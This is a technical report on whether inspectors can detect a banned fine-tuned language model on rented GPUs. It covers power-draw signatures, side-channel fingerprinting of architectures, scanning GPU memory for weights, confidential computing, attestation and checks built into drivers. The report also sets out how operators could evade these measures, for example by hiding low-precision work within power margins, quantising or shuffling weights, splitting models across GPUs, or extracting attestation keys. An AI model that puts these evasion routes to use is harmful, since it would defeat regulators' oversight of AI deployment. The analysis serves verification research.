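A power meter shows only a GPU's total draw. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy used per operation on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, and found that it varies too much for an inspector to infer much from the total. A 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers in the calculation. An inspector who doesn't know the true figure has to allow for the highest one. An operator whose declared work uses the lowest figure can use the difference to run hidden 8-bit operations. These take about 0.51 picojoules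 each, so the operator can run roughly two for every declared operation.

The GPU's speed also limits how much work can be hidden. Under both limits, the hidden work could in the worst case equal 116% of everything the GPU could have done at 16 bits. The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run twice as fast. This worst case assumes that every condition favors the operator at once, but the researchers did construct a schedule that hid at least 41%.

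The limit falls to 5.9% if the inspector can re-run the declared work under the same conditions and the operator accepts further restrictions. Declarations therefore make a power meter much more useful. The limit covers operations of any kind, so it applies to inference as well as training. On an A100, though, 5.9% is still about 18 trillion operations a second, enough arithmetic for a small model with 14 billion weights to produce some 650 tokens a second. A customer who replaces a permitted model with a banned one of the same size does not need this margin, because the total energy would hardly change.

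### Whether the signature check would notice a different model

Kimpson used only one model, so the experiments did not test whether the signature check can tell declared inference from inference with a different model. Any answer would be a guess based on the check's other results.

When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings, the check flagged every window of prefill, even though the same model was running, because prefill and decode load the GPU differently. A model of a very different size or design might also change the GPU's load, or the timing of each step, enough to be detected.

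Other results suggest that two similar models would be hard to separate:

- **The margin was thin even for training.** Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while most of the undeclared work, including training, scored between 0.66 and 0.71. Inference with another model has no weight update and would probably look more like the declared work than training does.
- **The same model looked different on different days.** A short recording from one day flagged 29% of the same model's decode on other days, against 11% of the rest of its own run. Recording on several days fixed this, but it also taught the detector to accept more variation. The difference between two models with the same architecture could easily be smaller than that.
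- **The measurements were not chosen for this task.** Kimpson adapted them from Gargiulo and Kulp, who had picked them to separate training from inference. They work on unfamiliar models partly because inference with one model looks much like inference with another.

Two models with the same architecture may draw slightly different currents, because the numbers in a calculation affect how much energy it uses. On the A100, energy use varied by a factor of up to about 1.9 between extremes such as multiplying only zeros and multiplying numbers chosen to use as much energy as possible, but two ordinary language models would differ far less.

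Gargiulo and Kulp have published ten inference recordings for each of their 17 models, including two with 14 billion weights, so anyone could run a first test of whether a classifier can tell the models apart. Success would show only that the current differs between architectures under fixed conditions. The recordings do not include a model alongside a fine-tuned copy of itself, which is the comparison needed to enforce a ban on particular weights.

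### Approving known work or searching for banned work

An inspector who searches for a banned model by its power draw needs to know the pattern it produces. That could mean recording the model on every type of GPU, at every common level of quantisation and with every popular serving program. The model's owner can then produce a version that is not in the collection. An inspector who instead checks for known, approved work avoids this problem, because any banned model would be undeclared, even one the inspector has never heard of.

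Kimpson also trained an ordinary classifier on the same GPU, using examples of both training and declared work. Like the signature check, it caught all 188 hidden episodes. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of decode windows, compared with 0.6% for the signature check. The experiments therefore do not show that the signature check, which approves known work, is much more accurate. Its main advantage is that it requires less knowledge of what evaders might do.

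The tradeoff is that Kimpson's monitor flags all undeclared work as suspicious. It was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI programs, while the classifier raised no alarm. The score also can't be used to identify the undeclared work, because hidden training, open training and harmless scientific computing all scored about the same. Kimpson therefore suggests treating an alarm like an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry but does not prove a violation.

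This would probably be workable for large AI services. Scher and Thiergart expect that a large share of AI chips will serve a small number of popular models, each of which could have its own signature. They also expect a model's signature to be much the same whether users ask about sport or cybersecurity, so inspectors could record it with harmless prompts and would not need to see sensitive ones.

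The burden would be much heavier for a researcher who rents one GPU and runs something different every day. Under Scher and Thiergart's proposal, inspectors need access to the code again for each new type of workload with its own signature. They might have to live on site, with limited contact with home, so that they cannot leak what they learn. Since a recording made one day does not work well the next, the researcher could move on to another model before the inspectors finish recording the first.

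Nobody has measured how different a job must be to count as new. A change of prompt length or serving software might be enough. Scher and Thiergart were unsure whether the same model would need separate signatures on 16 chips and on 128. A long list of approved workloads could also weaken the check, because a prohibited model would probably be easier to hide among more kinds of accepted activity. Kimpson did not test how well the method works as the list grows.

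Baker and colleagues suggest reducing the burden on non-AI work by, for example, moving it to other kinds of chips or letting inspectors read the code when it is not sensitive. Their scheme would exempt a researcher with one GPU, but a ban on running a small model could not include that exemption.

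## Telling one model from another by how it computes

Nobody has tested whether Kimpson's power monitor would detect one model replacing another. Security researchers have studied a similar problem for years, because a thief may want to copy the architecture of a company's model. Their experiments show that someone who can measure a GPU's activity can often work out the architecture, but they show much less about the weights.

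### How an architecture shapes the work

Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of similar layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks mostly multiply by large grids of weights called matrices. This sequence repeats once per layer. The model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token, determines how large the matrices are.

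A rule of thumb gives the size of a standard transformer:

*number of weights ≈ 12 × layers × width²*

Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, two of the seventeen models that Gargiulo and Kulp ran on an H200, both have 40 layers and a width of 5,120. The rule gives 12.6 billion weights, and the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back account for much of the rest. A model with 10 layers and a width of 10,240 would also have 12.6 billion by the rule and need about as much memory and arithmetic, but it would process each token in 10 long steps instead of 40 short ones. To tell the 10-layer model from a 40-layer one, an observer needs to see the individual steps as well as the total memory and arithmetic.

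A GPU carries out each step by running small programs called kernels. *InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2026) found that each combination of layer type and size leads to a particular kernel. A list of the kernels and their running times can therefore serve as a fingerprint of the architecture.

Numerical precision also affects the timing. Since an A100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, the same layer can take half as long at the lower precision.

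Some models also divide their feed-forward blocks into many smaller networks, called experts. A component called the router picks a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, uses 6 of 64. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reduces computation by 85%. A mixture-of-experts model keeps all its weights in memory but reads only some of them for each token, so it runs much faster than its size in memory would suggest. An observer who can measure both speed and memory use might notice the mismatch.

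### Working back to the architecture

Researchers have used very different kinds of access to try to recover a model's architecture. Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Wave*, used detailed GPU counters from a profiler, a tool that programmers use to find slow code. Anwar and colleagues (first released in 2023) also used a profiler, but needed only totals for each kernel. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, used power and temperature readings that any user of the GPU can request. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, used an antenna to pick up the radio waves that a GPU gives off.

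| Study | Access needed | Models tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Profiler with 24 detailed counters | Versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen | 87–93% for families of inference work |
| Anwar and colleagues | Profiler with totals for each kernel | 90 architectures in 21 families | 100%, or 75% across different GPUs |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Ordinary user account on the GPU | 8 language and 8 vision models | 89% for the language model's family, 85% for the vision model's |
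| Xiao and colleagues | Antenna up to 6 metres away | 260 architectures absent from the training data | 97.6% for layer types, 94.0% for layer settings |

The accuracy figure for Xu and colleagues comes from Rahman and Tajdari, who describe the task as separating families of inference work. The code published with the study, sept-usc's *Wave* (2026), instead tests whether a model is as large as its operator claims. It looks for a smaller model that could have produced the same counter readings. In the tests, the claimed minimum is 25% above or below the true size. This could help a customer who suspects that a cloud service has substituted a cheaper model, but it could not distinguish two models with 14 billion weights each.

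Rahman and Tajdari also report that the profiler makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long. A provider might be able to use it for occasional short samples, but could not monitor a working service continuously.

Xiao and colleagues show most clearly how an observer can infer a model's architecture from a GPU's radio emissions. Different layers read and write memory in different patterns, and this activity changes the strength of the emissions. Their software labels each moment of a recording with a type of layer, then estimates each layer's settings, such as its width. They trained it on memory activity recorded directly from 2,300 architectures and radio signals from another 260.

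Because the software builds its description layer by layer, it can describe an architecture it has never seen. Even five types of layer can form about 10⁷⁰ different networks of 100 layers, far too many to list. But correcting the reconstructed sequence of layers took, on average, about 14 changes for every 100 layers. That might still be accurate enough to find the closest match among known models.

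Anwar's and Chaudhuri's teams built classifiers that can only choose from a fixed list, and each team tested its classifier on models that were also in its training data. A detector of banned models would need to recognise when a workload is not on its list, as is true of most cloud workloads. A score of 100% on 90 known architectures, only 10 of them language models, doesn't show that a classifier can recognise unlisted workloads.

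Chaudhuri and colleagues' list also includes models from different families that have the same number of layers, the same width and the same number of attention heads, which are the parallel parts of an attention block. T5-small matches a MarianMT translation model in all three, and T5-large matches one of Meta's translation models. This may be one reason the classifier identified a language model's family only 89% of the time, although, given the family, it could always tell the T5 models apart.

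### What memory and speed show about the rented H200

None of the four studies covers the customer who serves a banned model with 14 billion weights on an H200. Some simple arithmetic shows what an observer could learn. At 16 bits per weight, the model fills 28 gigabytes, and the GPU has to read essentially all of it to produce one token for one user. Nvidia gives the H200's peak memory bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes a second, which sets a ceiling on speed:

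*tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights = 4,800 ÷ 28 ≈ 171*

The real speed would be lower, because the GPU also has to read the key-value cache and rarely reaches its peak bandwidth. The ceiling is the same for any dense model of this size (one that uses all its weights for every token), whether it is banned or permitted.

Quantisation moves the ceiling:

| Model | Memory for weights | Ceiling for one user |
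|---|---|---|
| 14 billion weights at 16 bits | 28 GB | 171 tokens a second |
| 14 billion weights at 8 bits | 14 GB | 343 |
| 7 billion weights at 16 bits | 14 GB | 343 |
| 14 billion weights at 4 bits | 7 GB | 686 |
| 3.5 billion weights at 16 bits | 7 GB | 686 |

By these measures, the banned model at 4 bits looks like a model a quarter of its size, but its prefill often takes longer. Serving software often stores weights at 4 bits and converts them back to 16 before multiplying. This speeds up decode, which is limited mostly by memory bandwidth, but hardly reduces the arithmetic in prefill. At the H200's theoretical peak of roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, prefill for a 2,000-token prompt would take about 56 milliseconds with 14 billion weights and 14 milliseconds with 3.5 billion, so an observer who knew the length of the prompt could tell the two models apart.

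Speed can also rule out large models but not small ones. If a service produces 300 tokens a second for a single user, the GPU cannot be reading more than 16 gigabytes per token. A service that produces 50 could be running a model of almost any size, because its owner can slow down a small model.

### More users and more GPUs

The calculation assumes one user, but most services handle several users' requests in a batch. The GPU can then read the weights once and produce a token for each user. With 32 users, the ceiling is still close to 171 tokens a second per user, but the total is almost 5,500. An observer who saw only the total and assumed a single user would conclude that the model had fewer than half a billion weights.

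This advantage ends at about 200 users. The arithmetic for 200 tokens takes 5.6 milliseconds at peak speed, nearly as long as the 5.8 milliseconds needed to read the weights. With more users, the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and each user's answer slows down.

Long conversations lower the ceiling sooner, because every user has a separate cache. Qwen3-14B needs about 0.16 megabytes of cache per token at 16 bits, so 32 conversations of 10,000 tokens each would add 52 gigabytes to what the GPU reads at every step, lowering the ceiling from 171 to about 60 tokens a second for each user. An observer would therefore need to know how many people were using the model and how long their conversations were to estimate its size from its speed.

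Batching also makes a mixture-of-experts model harder to recognise. If such a model had 28 gigabytes of weights and read only 15% of them for each token, it could generate at most about 1,140 tokens a second for a single user. But different users' tokens go to different experts. If the router chose 6 of 64 experts at random for each of 32 users, the batch would need about 96% of the experts at every step. The GPU would then read almost as much as for a dense model.

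Splitting a model across GPUs causes a different error. If the customer divides every matrix between two H200s, each GPU holds only 14 gigabytes and appears to be running a model with 7 billion weights. The maximum speed for one user doubles to 343 tokens a second, before accounting for the time the GPUs spend exchanging results. The customer could instead put the first 20 layers on one GPU and the last 20 on the other. Each GPU would again hold 14 gigabytes, but a single user's answer would be no faster than on one GPU because the two would take turns. Either way, an observer needs to find out which GPUs are working together, for example from the traffic between them, and add up their memory use.

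### Whether an observer could see single layers

Size and speed cannot distinguish Qwen3-14B from Phi-4, so an observer would have to look at the layers. At 171 tokens a second, the GPU runs 40 layers in 5.8 milliseconds, or about 0.15 milliseconds per layer. Xiao and colleagues reduced their recordings to 10,000 samples a second, which would leave only one or two samples for each layer. Their software was less accurate on some kinds of layer even when those layers lasted tens of milliseconds. Chaudhuri and colleagues took seven readings a second, so each reading would cover about 24 tokens, which can show a model's typical power use but not its individual layers.

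Faster measurements are possible. The radio equipment originally collected 8 million samples a second, and the current probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used is also fast enough to follow 6,900 layers a second. Prefill would be easier to study, because each layer takes longer when it processes many tokens at once. For a 2,000-token prompt, each layer would take at least 1.4 milliseconds.

But an observer who could time each layer might still struggle to tell these two models apart. Their feed-forward blocks are 17,408 and 17,920 numbers wide, a difference of only 3%. A small change in prompt length could easily affect the timing more than that difference does. The observer would probably need controlled prompts or many recordings.

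### Why a fine-tuned copy looks like the original

Fine-tuning usually doesn't change any of these measurements. A GPU takes as long to multiply by 0.1 as by 0.2, so changing a weight doesn't change how long a layer takes. In a dense model, the order of the kernels and the amount of data they read depend on the architecture, the precision, the serving software and the length of the text. Ding and colleagues also describe dense models as following fixed computational paths. A permitted base model and a banned fine-tuned copy of it would therefore have nearly the same fingerprint.

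LoRA is a partial exception, because it trains a small set of added weights. If the owner keeps these weights separate, the GPU does extra small multiplications, which a detailed recording might reveal. But the owner can merge the added weights into the original matrices before serving the model, which removes the extra multiplications.

Many real models share an architecture in this way. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base version of DeepSeek-V3, so the two have the same layers and the same number of weights. Anwar and colleagues observe that fine-tuning a large pre-trained model for particular tasks is now the dominant approach in industry. They argue that attackers therefore have less need to steal weights, because knowing which public model a company started from already tells them a lot. For a regulator, this trend means that many lawful products can share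 one architecture. If 1,000 customers use the same architecture and one of them is running a banned fine-tuned copy, even a perfect architecture detector would flag all 1,000.

### Where the weights do leave a trace

Two models could perform the same operations at the same speed and still draw slightly different amounts of power, because the energy that an A100 used per operation varied with the numbers in the calculation.

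It is difficult to tell what caused a difference in energy use. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the energy per operation also depends on the chip's voltage and the number format, both of which an operator controls. Users' prompts also affect it by changing the numbers in the calculation. A longer recording would average out random noise in the meter, but it would not remove these influences.

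More intrusive measurements can reveal a model's weights. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered both weights and architectures from physical signals, and Anwar and colleagues mention an attack that did this on small embedded devices. A regulator's task might be easier than a thief's, because the regulator would already have a copy of the banned weights and would only need to check whether the signals fit them better than they fit the permitted model. But this would probably require a sensor very close to the chip and knowledge of the text the model was processing, and an inspector with that much access could more easily ask to see the weights.

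Mixture-of-experts models offer a more practical signal, because their weights affect which experts the router chooses. Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V2 Lite prompts about different illnesses and counted how many tokens each expert processed. Of the model's 1,664 experts across 26 layers, 353 had significantly different workloads between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia, and 85 did between prompts about liver cancer and prompts about colon cancer. Ding and colleagues then showed that an attacker could observe such patterns through GPU performance counters.

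Fine-tuning can also change which experts the router selects, so the pattern of selected experts might distinguish a fine-tuned copy from its base model if both received the same prompts. Ding and colleagues did not test this, since they were trying to recover users' text. In ordinary use, differences between users' prompts could hide the effect of fine-tuning, and a busy server would mix many users' tokens.

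The method would also compromise users' privacy. Ding and colleagues inferred private details from patients' health records with 99.8% success and reconstructed 92.8% of the model's responses. An inspector who monitored experts closely enough to identify a model might therefore be able to read its users' conversations. The method would not work on the dense model in the running example.

Weights also determine when a model stops writing. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length before it answers, so R1 usually spends much longer in decode than V3 does on the same question. An observer might notice this difference across many requests, but a permitted reasoning model would also write long answers, and an owner could limit the length of answers.

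### Changing the shape, and choosing what to ban

The owner of a banned model can also alter the computation deliberately. The WAVE code from sept-usc includes a test in which an evader divides large multiplications into several smaller ones to make a model look smaller than it is. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest hiding an architecture by pruning the model, which removes some of its less important weights, or by distillation, which trains a different model to imitate it. They propose making several such versions and switching between them at random. These methods take effort, and pruning or distillation may make the model worse, but they are probably still practical for someone serving a small model.

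An honest customer can change the fingerprint unintentionally. Xiao and colleagues found that the same type of layer produces different radio signals depending on which calculation method the software uses. Anwar and colleagues' accuracy fell from 100% to 75% across different GPUs, although more varied training data helped. An antenna would also be harder to use in a data centre than in the rooms where Xiao and colleagues tested theirs, because thousands of GPUs would emit similar signals side by side.

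Some sources of data may also disappear. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia, the company replied that operators should disable telemetry for sensitive uses such as confidential computing. Doing so would protect customers from spying by other tenants, but it would also remove readings that a regulator might want.

How useful architecture is as evidence depends on what the government bans. If it bans a base model and every version derived from it, the similarity between them helps the inspector, because fine-tuning changes a model's hash but not its fingerprint. A match would be especially strong evidence if the architecture were unusual, such as a private design stolen from one company. If the base model is legal and popular, a match provides almost no evidence about whether a customer is breaking the rules, and the inspector has to examine the model's weights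 or outputs.

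## Reading model weights in memory, and encryption that prevents it

While a model runs, its weights sit in memory in a form that the GPU can use. An inspector who could read that memory could compare the weights with those of a banned model, instead of inferring the model from power use or timing. Cloud providers already scan the memory of rented machines for other reasons, but these scans cover the computer's main memory, and a running model's weights are mostly in the GPU's memory.

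### How a provider scans a rented machine

The hypervisor decides which part of the host's main memory each virtual machine uses, so it can read what the customer's programs store there. Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection service uses this ability to look for cryptocurrency miners and other malicious software. Criminals who break into cloud accounts often use them to mine coins at the owner's expense. Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* cites a figure of 86% for the share of compromised machines used this way.

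Google Cloud describes a scan that works roughly like this:

1. The hypervisor reads the memory of a running machine from outside, without pausing it or installing anything in it.
2. The scanner computes hashes of memory pages, the small blocks into which a computer divides its memory, and compares them with hashes of known mining programs.
3. It also searches for telltale patterns, such as the constants that mining calculations use.
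4. If it finds a match, it tries to identify the program responsible and reports it.

The scan runs as soon as someone creates the machine and every 30 minutes after that. Malware inside the machine has little chance to interfere, but the customer can turn the service off. That option makes sense for a product that protects customers from intruders. A regulator trying to catch the customers would have to make the scan compulsory.

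Page hashes work well for detecting mining software because many people run the same unmodified program. The hashes would also match banned weights loaded without changes. However, Google's documentation covers the virtual machine's memory and disks but does not mention GPU memory.

The weights pass through main memory on their way to the GPU, but only when the service starts. If the copy in main memory lasts for one minute, a scan every 30 minutes has about a 1 in 30 chance of catching it. Operating systems often keep recently read files in spare memory for longer, which would improve the odds, but an inspector couldn't rely on this.

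### What a network card can see

Nvidia's scanner, DOCA Argus, runs on a BlueField network card, which has its own processors and is separate from the host. According to Nvidia's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, the card reads selected parts of the host's main memory directly, so the host needs no monitoring program. To interpret the raw bytes, Argus identifies the version of Linux on the host and uses a map of where that version keeps its records of running programs, open files and network connections. It then checks this activity against a set of rules and raises alerts.

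For the customer with the rented H200, Argus could report the GPU's make and model, which programs are using it, how busy it is, and the names and sizes of files that programs open. A program that opens 28 gigabytes of files and then keeps the GPU busy may well be serving a 14-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight.

Identifying the model is harder. Argus reports the hash of each container image, a package that holds a program and the files it needs. Nvidia suggests that other systems could look up these hashes in software repositories to help identify AI models. This works if the customer starts a well-known package with the model inside, but not if the customer changes anything in the package or downloads the weights after starting it. Argus hashes an open data file only when it detects that the contents may have changed, so it would not normally hash the weights.

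Nvidia's list of the data that Argus collects does not include the contents of GPU memory. As documented, then, neither service reads the memory that holds a running model's weights. Both are tools for a provider to monitor its tenants, and an operator who owns the host and the network card could switch them off.

### Finding the weights on the GPU

Data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor. The GPU manages this memory itself, so a scanner built for main memory can't simply search GPU memory too. But the provider can usually read it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that unless confidential computing is on, the host's administrators can freely read and change GPU memory through a window that the GPU opens over its PCIe connection.

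An unprotected model would be fairly easy to find in memory. In *CloakLM* (2026), Jain, Go and Mahajan report that common AI software puts weights in large, continuous blocks, in the order it loads them. Drawing on earlier attacks, they conclude that someone could use the raw bytes alone to work out where layers begin, what shape the matrices are and what values they contain.

Reading the memory doesn't have to take long either. In *GPUBreach* (2026), security researchers copied about 16 gigabytes of model weights from a GPU in a minute and a half. At that speed, copying 28 gigabytes would take less than three minutes, and copying all 141 gigabytes of an H200's memory would take about 13 minutes.

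### Why an exact match is fragile

The simplest test would be to hash each page of GPU memory and look for the result in a list of hashes made from the banned model. A 28-gigabyte model fills about 6.8 million pages of 4,096 bytes each. A single match would be strong evidence that the model was present, provided the page held ordinary weights and not, for example, only zeros. But a customer can easily eliminate nearly all the matches without trying to hide anything.

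Quantisation is the most common reason that weights in memory don't match a known hash. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid ran inference with seven language models, and six of them used only 4 or 8 bits per weight. A regulator could add hashes for popular quantised versions, but there are many ways to quantise a model, and each can produce different bytes.

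Splitting the model across GPUs also changes where the weights sit in memory. If each row of a matrix has 5,120 weights at two bytes each, and the customer divides every row between two H200s, each GPU stores half of the first row followed immediately by half of the second. Most pages then combine weights that were previously on different pages, and only one page in five keeps its old contents.

Serving software may also rearrange weights so that the GPU can read them faster, and the best order depends on the software and the chip. Full fine-tuning alters most pages too, even if each weight changes only slightly.

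Someone who wants to hide a model can go further by shuffling its weights and scattering them across GPU memory. Jain and colleagues built a program that does this while inference still runs at close to normal speed. They designed it to stop thieves from copying models, but it would also obstruct an inspector who saw only raw memory. It offers no protection against someone who controls the host or can read the records of where each piece went, so an inspector with those records could reassemble the model.

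### Comparing samples instead of hashes

A hash shows only whether two blocks are identical, while a statistical comparison measures how similar they are. *GPUBreach* includes a small test of the statistical approach. The test compared the average, spread and share of zeros among the weights in each layer with those of four base models that had 7 or 8 billion weights. Seven other versions of these models, most of them fine-tuned, scored at least 0.97 against their own base model, where 1 is a perfect match. Most unrelated models scored below 0.3, but Mistral scored 0.94 against Llama 2, so a threshold of 0.9 would have wrongly matched the two. The chat version of Llama 2 scored exactly the same as the base version, so these statistics can identify a model's family but can't distinguish a banned fine-tuned copy from its permitted parent.

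A regulator with a copy of the banned weights could instead compare them with the weights in memory, position by position. For two unrelated models, the correlation across 10,000 weights should be close to zero, give or take about 0.01. If quantising the banned model adds rounding errors a tenth as large as a typical weight, its correlation with the original is still about 0.995.

This could even separate a fine-tuned copy from its parent, if the regulator had both sets of weights. The inspector would check whether the differences between the memory sample and the parent follow the changes that fine-tuning made:

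*separation in standard errors ≈ √(number of weights sampled) × (size of fine-tuning change ÷ size of rounding error)*

If fine-tuning changed each weight by 1% of its typical size and the rounding error is 10%, a sample of 10,000 weights gives a signal of √10,000 × 0.1 = 10 standard errors, far too large to be chance. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes that rounding errors behave like random noise. The inspector would also have to match each weight in memory to its counterpart in the reference copy, which shuffling makes difficult. Still, the weights provide a much clearer signal than a power or timing trace.

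### What confidential computing hides

All of this depends on reading the memory, and confidential computing is designed to stop the provider from doing so. Banks, hospitals and AI companies want to rent hardware without trusting its owner with their data or models.

The computer's main processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. The GPU then extends this protection. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025), data normally travels between the virtual machine and the GPU through a shared area of main memory called a bounce buffer. The host can read this buffer, but the data in it is encrypted.

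What the host can read depends on the GPU's generation. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the newer B200 to Blackwell.

| Where the data is | Ordinary rental | H200 with confidential computing | B200 with confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Host can read it | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Connection between main memory and GPU | Host can read it | Encrypted | Encrypted |
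| GPU memory | Host can read it | Not encrypted, but the GPU blocks the host | Not encrypted, but the GPU blocks the host |
| Links between GPUs | Not encrypted | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

Sources disagree about whether GPU memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that Blackwell chips encrypt it, but Jain and colleagues and Tinfoil (2026), a confidential-computing company, describe it as unencrypted. Jain and colleagues explain that the GPU reads the weights so often that decrypting them every time would be far too slow. Nvidia does encrypt traffic to the memory of one Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, but that card's memory chips are outside the GPU package. Whether the memory is encrypted hardly matters for a provider's scanner, because the GPU's firewall blocks the host from reading it either way.

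The provider does not hold the keys to the GPU connection. The GPU and the driver inside the customer's virtual machine agree on a shared secret when they start up, and derive the working keys from it. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys on an H100. The hypervisor cannot access them, and they disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

A provider that sells this protection therefore can't inspect the memory it covers. Google Cloud states that its threat scanner doesn't work on confidential virtual machines. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that in confidential computing mode the GPU disables its detailed performance counters and limits remote management to basic information about the card's health. This removes much of the evidence that researchers have used to identify model architectures. A probe on the power cable should still work, since Asad and Grunseid found that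 confidential computing did not increase the GPU's energy use or slow its calculations. However, the probe still has trouble telling similar models apart.

The more customers turn the protection on, the more visibility regulators will lose. Jain and colleagues write that most inference runs without it, and cite slowdowns of 10–20% as a reason. The slowdown seems to be shrinking. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured a performance loss of only 1–3% on well-configured B200s, although unsuitable settings could raise it to 30–40%. *Confidential LLM Inference* found that Microsoft and Google were already offering confidential H100s in 2025, and Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a newer system that protects 72 GPUs together. If the protection becomes standard, using it would not make a customer with a banned model stand out.

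### From known software to known weights

The same hardware might also replace inspection. Customers normally use attestation, the hardware's signed statement of what it has loaded, to check that a provider has given them a genuine, properly configured machine. A regulator could require customers to use it to show what they are running. Heim and colleagues saw no way to verify a deployed model without access to customers' code or data, but they thought confidential computing might eventually let customers prove such details without revealing anything else.

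To show that a machine is running an approved model, the evidence would have to establish five things in order:

1. The GPU is genuine. Nvidia builds a unique secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. The GPU has the right firmware and settings. It signs a report containing hashes of them, and a verifier compares these with values that Nvidia publishes.
3. The virtual machine started known software. The main processor signs a hash of what the machine loaded at launch.
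4. That software loaded particular weights. It has to hash the weights before copying them to the GPU and include the result in the signed evidence.
5. Those weights are producing the answers. Nobody can replace them afterwards or quietly send users' requests to a different model.

Current products cover the first three steps, which establish only that "this software started". The GPU's report, as Gu and colleagues describe it, covers firmware, configuration and driver version, but not the model. Two GPUs serving different models can therefore produce equally valid reports.

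The fourth step looks achievable because inspectors could review a small program that only hashes the weights and loads them. If the customer altered the program to report a false hash, the program's own hash would change and the third step would fail. Hashing adds little work, since the program needs to do it only at startup, and 28 gigabytes takes 14 seconds at 2 gigabytes a second.

The fifth step is harder because customers can normally install and run whatever they like on a rented machine. A program started later could overwrite the weights or load a second model beside the first. The virtual machine would have to allow only reviewed software to run, which suits a chatbot service better than a research group. Baker and colleagues list a broader version of this problem as an open research challenge. Even with trustworthy system software, a verifier must still determine what code is running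 and where the model and data are in memory, despite any attempt to disguise them.

Exact hashes are much more useful here than in a search for banned models, because a customer with an approved model wants its hash to match, and any altered copy fails the test. The drawback, as with declared power signatures, is that somebody has to approve every new version. Each quantised or fine-tuned copy would need its own entry, or customers would have to make it with an approved tool that certified the changes.

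A certificate also covers only the machine that produced it. The customer could run a permitted model on an attested H200 and the banned model on an unattested one. Attestation would prevent this only if every GPU had to attest before it could run, which would require trusted firmware on the chips.

Researchers have also shown, with the TEE.fail attack in 2025 and in later work, that people with physical access to a server can use inexpensive equipment to extract the keys that attestation depends on. Intel (2025) considers such attacks outside the scope of its protection, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. Nertney and Mandakolathur likewise exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" from what Nvidia's system is meant to stop. This matters little for the tenant with the rented H200, who can't open the server. But an operator could open it and might then produce false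 certificates for any model, so inspectors would need to guard the hardware as well as check its signatures.

### What else an inspector would see

A scanner that can read weights can probably also read users' prompts, the model's answers and the key-value cache. Asad and Grunseid point out that without confidential computing, all of these are exposed to whoever controls the machine. Investigators already use this exposure on personal computers. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) describes capturing a computer's main memory during a chat because memory can contain prompts that are never written to disk.

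Providers try to limit what their scanners collect. Google Cloud analyses memory with automated systems and promises to examine only what it needs to detect threats. In an earlier version of the Argus guide, Nvidia said the service did not violate privacy because it took information only from the operating system's records. But those records can be sensitive. The current version of Argus can report the commands someone types, the files their programs open and the computers they connect to.

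The weights are also a trade secret for many lawful customers, and a scanner that copies them in full could be used to steal them. The scanner would attract hackers because it could read every model in the data centre. Most of those models would be legal, since banned ones would presumably be rare.

Sampling would reduce this risk considerably. Ten thousand weights at two bytes each come to 20 kilobytes, which is less than a millionth of the 14-billion-parameter model and far too little to rebuild it. The scanner could compare the sample on the spot and send out only a similarity score. Customers would still have to trust that it read nothing else, so they would probably want to inspect its code. Attestation could then also certify that the scanner is the version they inspected.

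## Checks built into GPU drivers and chips

A customer can avoid attestation by moving a banned model to a machine that doesn't attest. A chip maker could try to prevent this by building a check into every GPU it sells, or into the software that a GPU needs to work. Nvidia did something similar in 2021, when it sold graphics cards that slowed down if they appeared to be mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within 15 months, miners could run most of those cards at full speed again.

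### What passes through a driver and a chip's firmware

When someone loads a banned model onto a rented H200 GPU, the model's weights pass through the driver on their way into the GPU's memory, so a check in the driver could sample them and compare them with a reference copy. The GPU also has firmware, which is software stored on the card that starts the chip, sets its clock speeds and power limits, and helps control which other software the card will accept.

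| Part | What passes through it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Requests for memory, kernels to load, data to copy | Whoever administers the machine it runs on |
| Firmware | Settings for power, clock speed and memory | The chip maker, if the card accepts only signed firmware |
| Circuits | Every operation and every byte | Nobody, once the chip has left the factory |

A check that found a match could refuse to load the kernels, slow the job down, or report it to the cloud provider or a regulator. If the match were wrong, refusing would stop a lawful service, while reporting would take up some of an investigator's time.

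The driver handles the most useful information, but it is also the easiest part to tamper with. When a cloud company gives a customer a whole GPU, the driver usually runs inside the customer's virtual machine, where the customer can replace it. Signed firmware is much harder to replace, but it handles less information about the job. The circuits handle all of the job's data, but nothing marks a model's weights as different from other data, such as the numbers in a weather simulation.

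### How Nvidia slowed Ethereum mining

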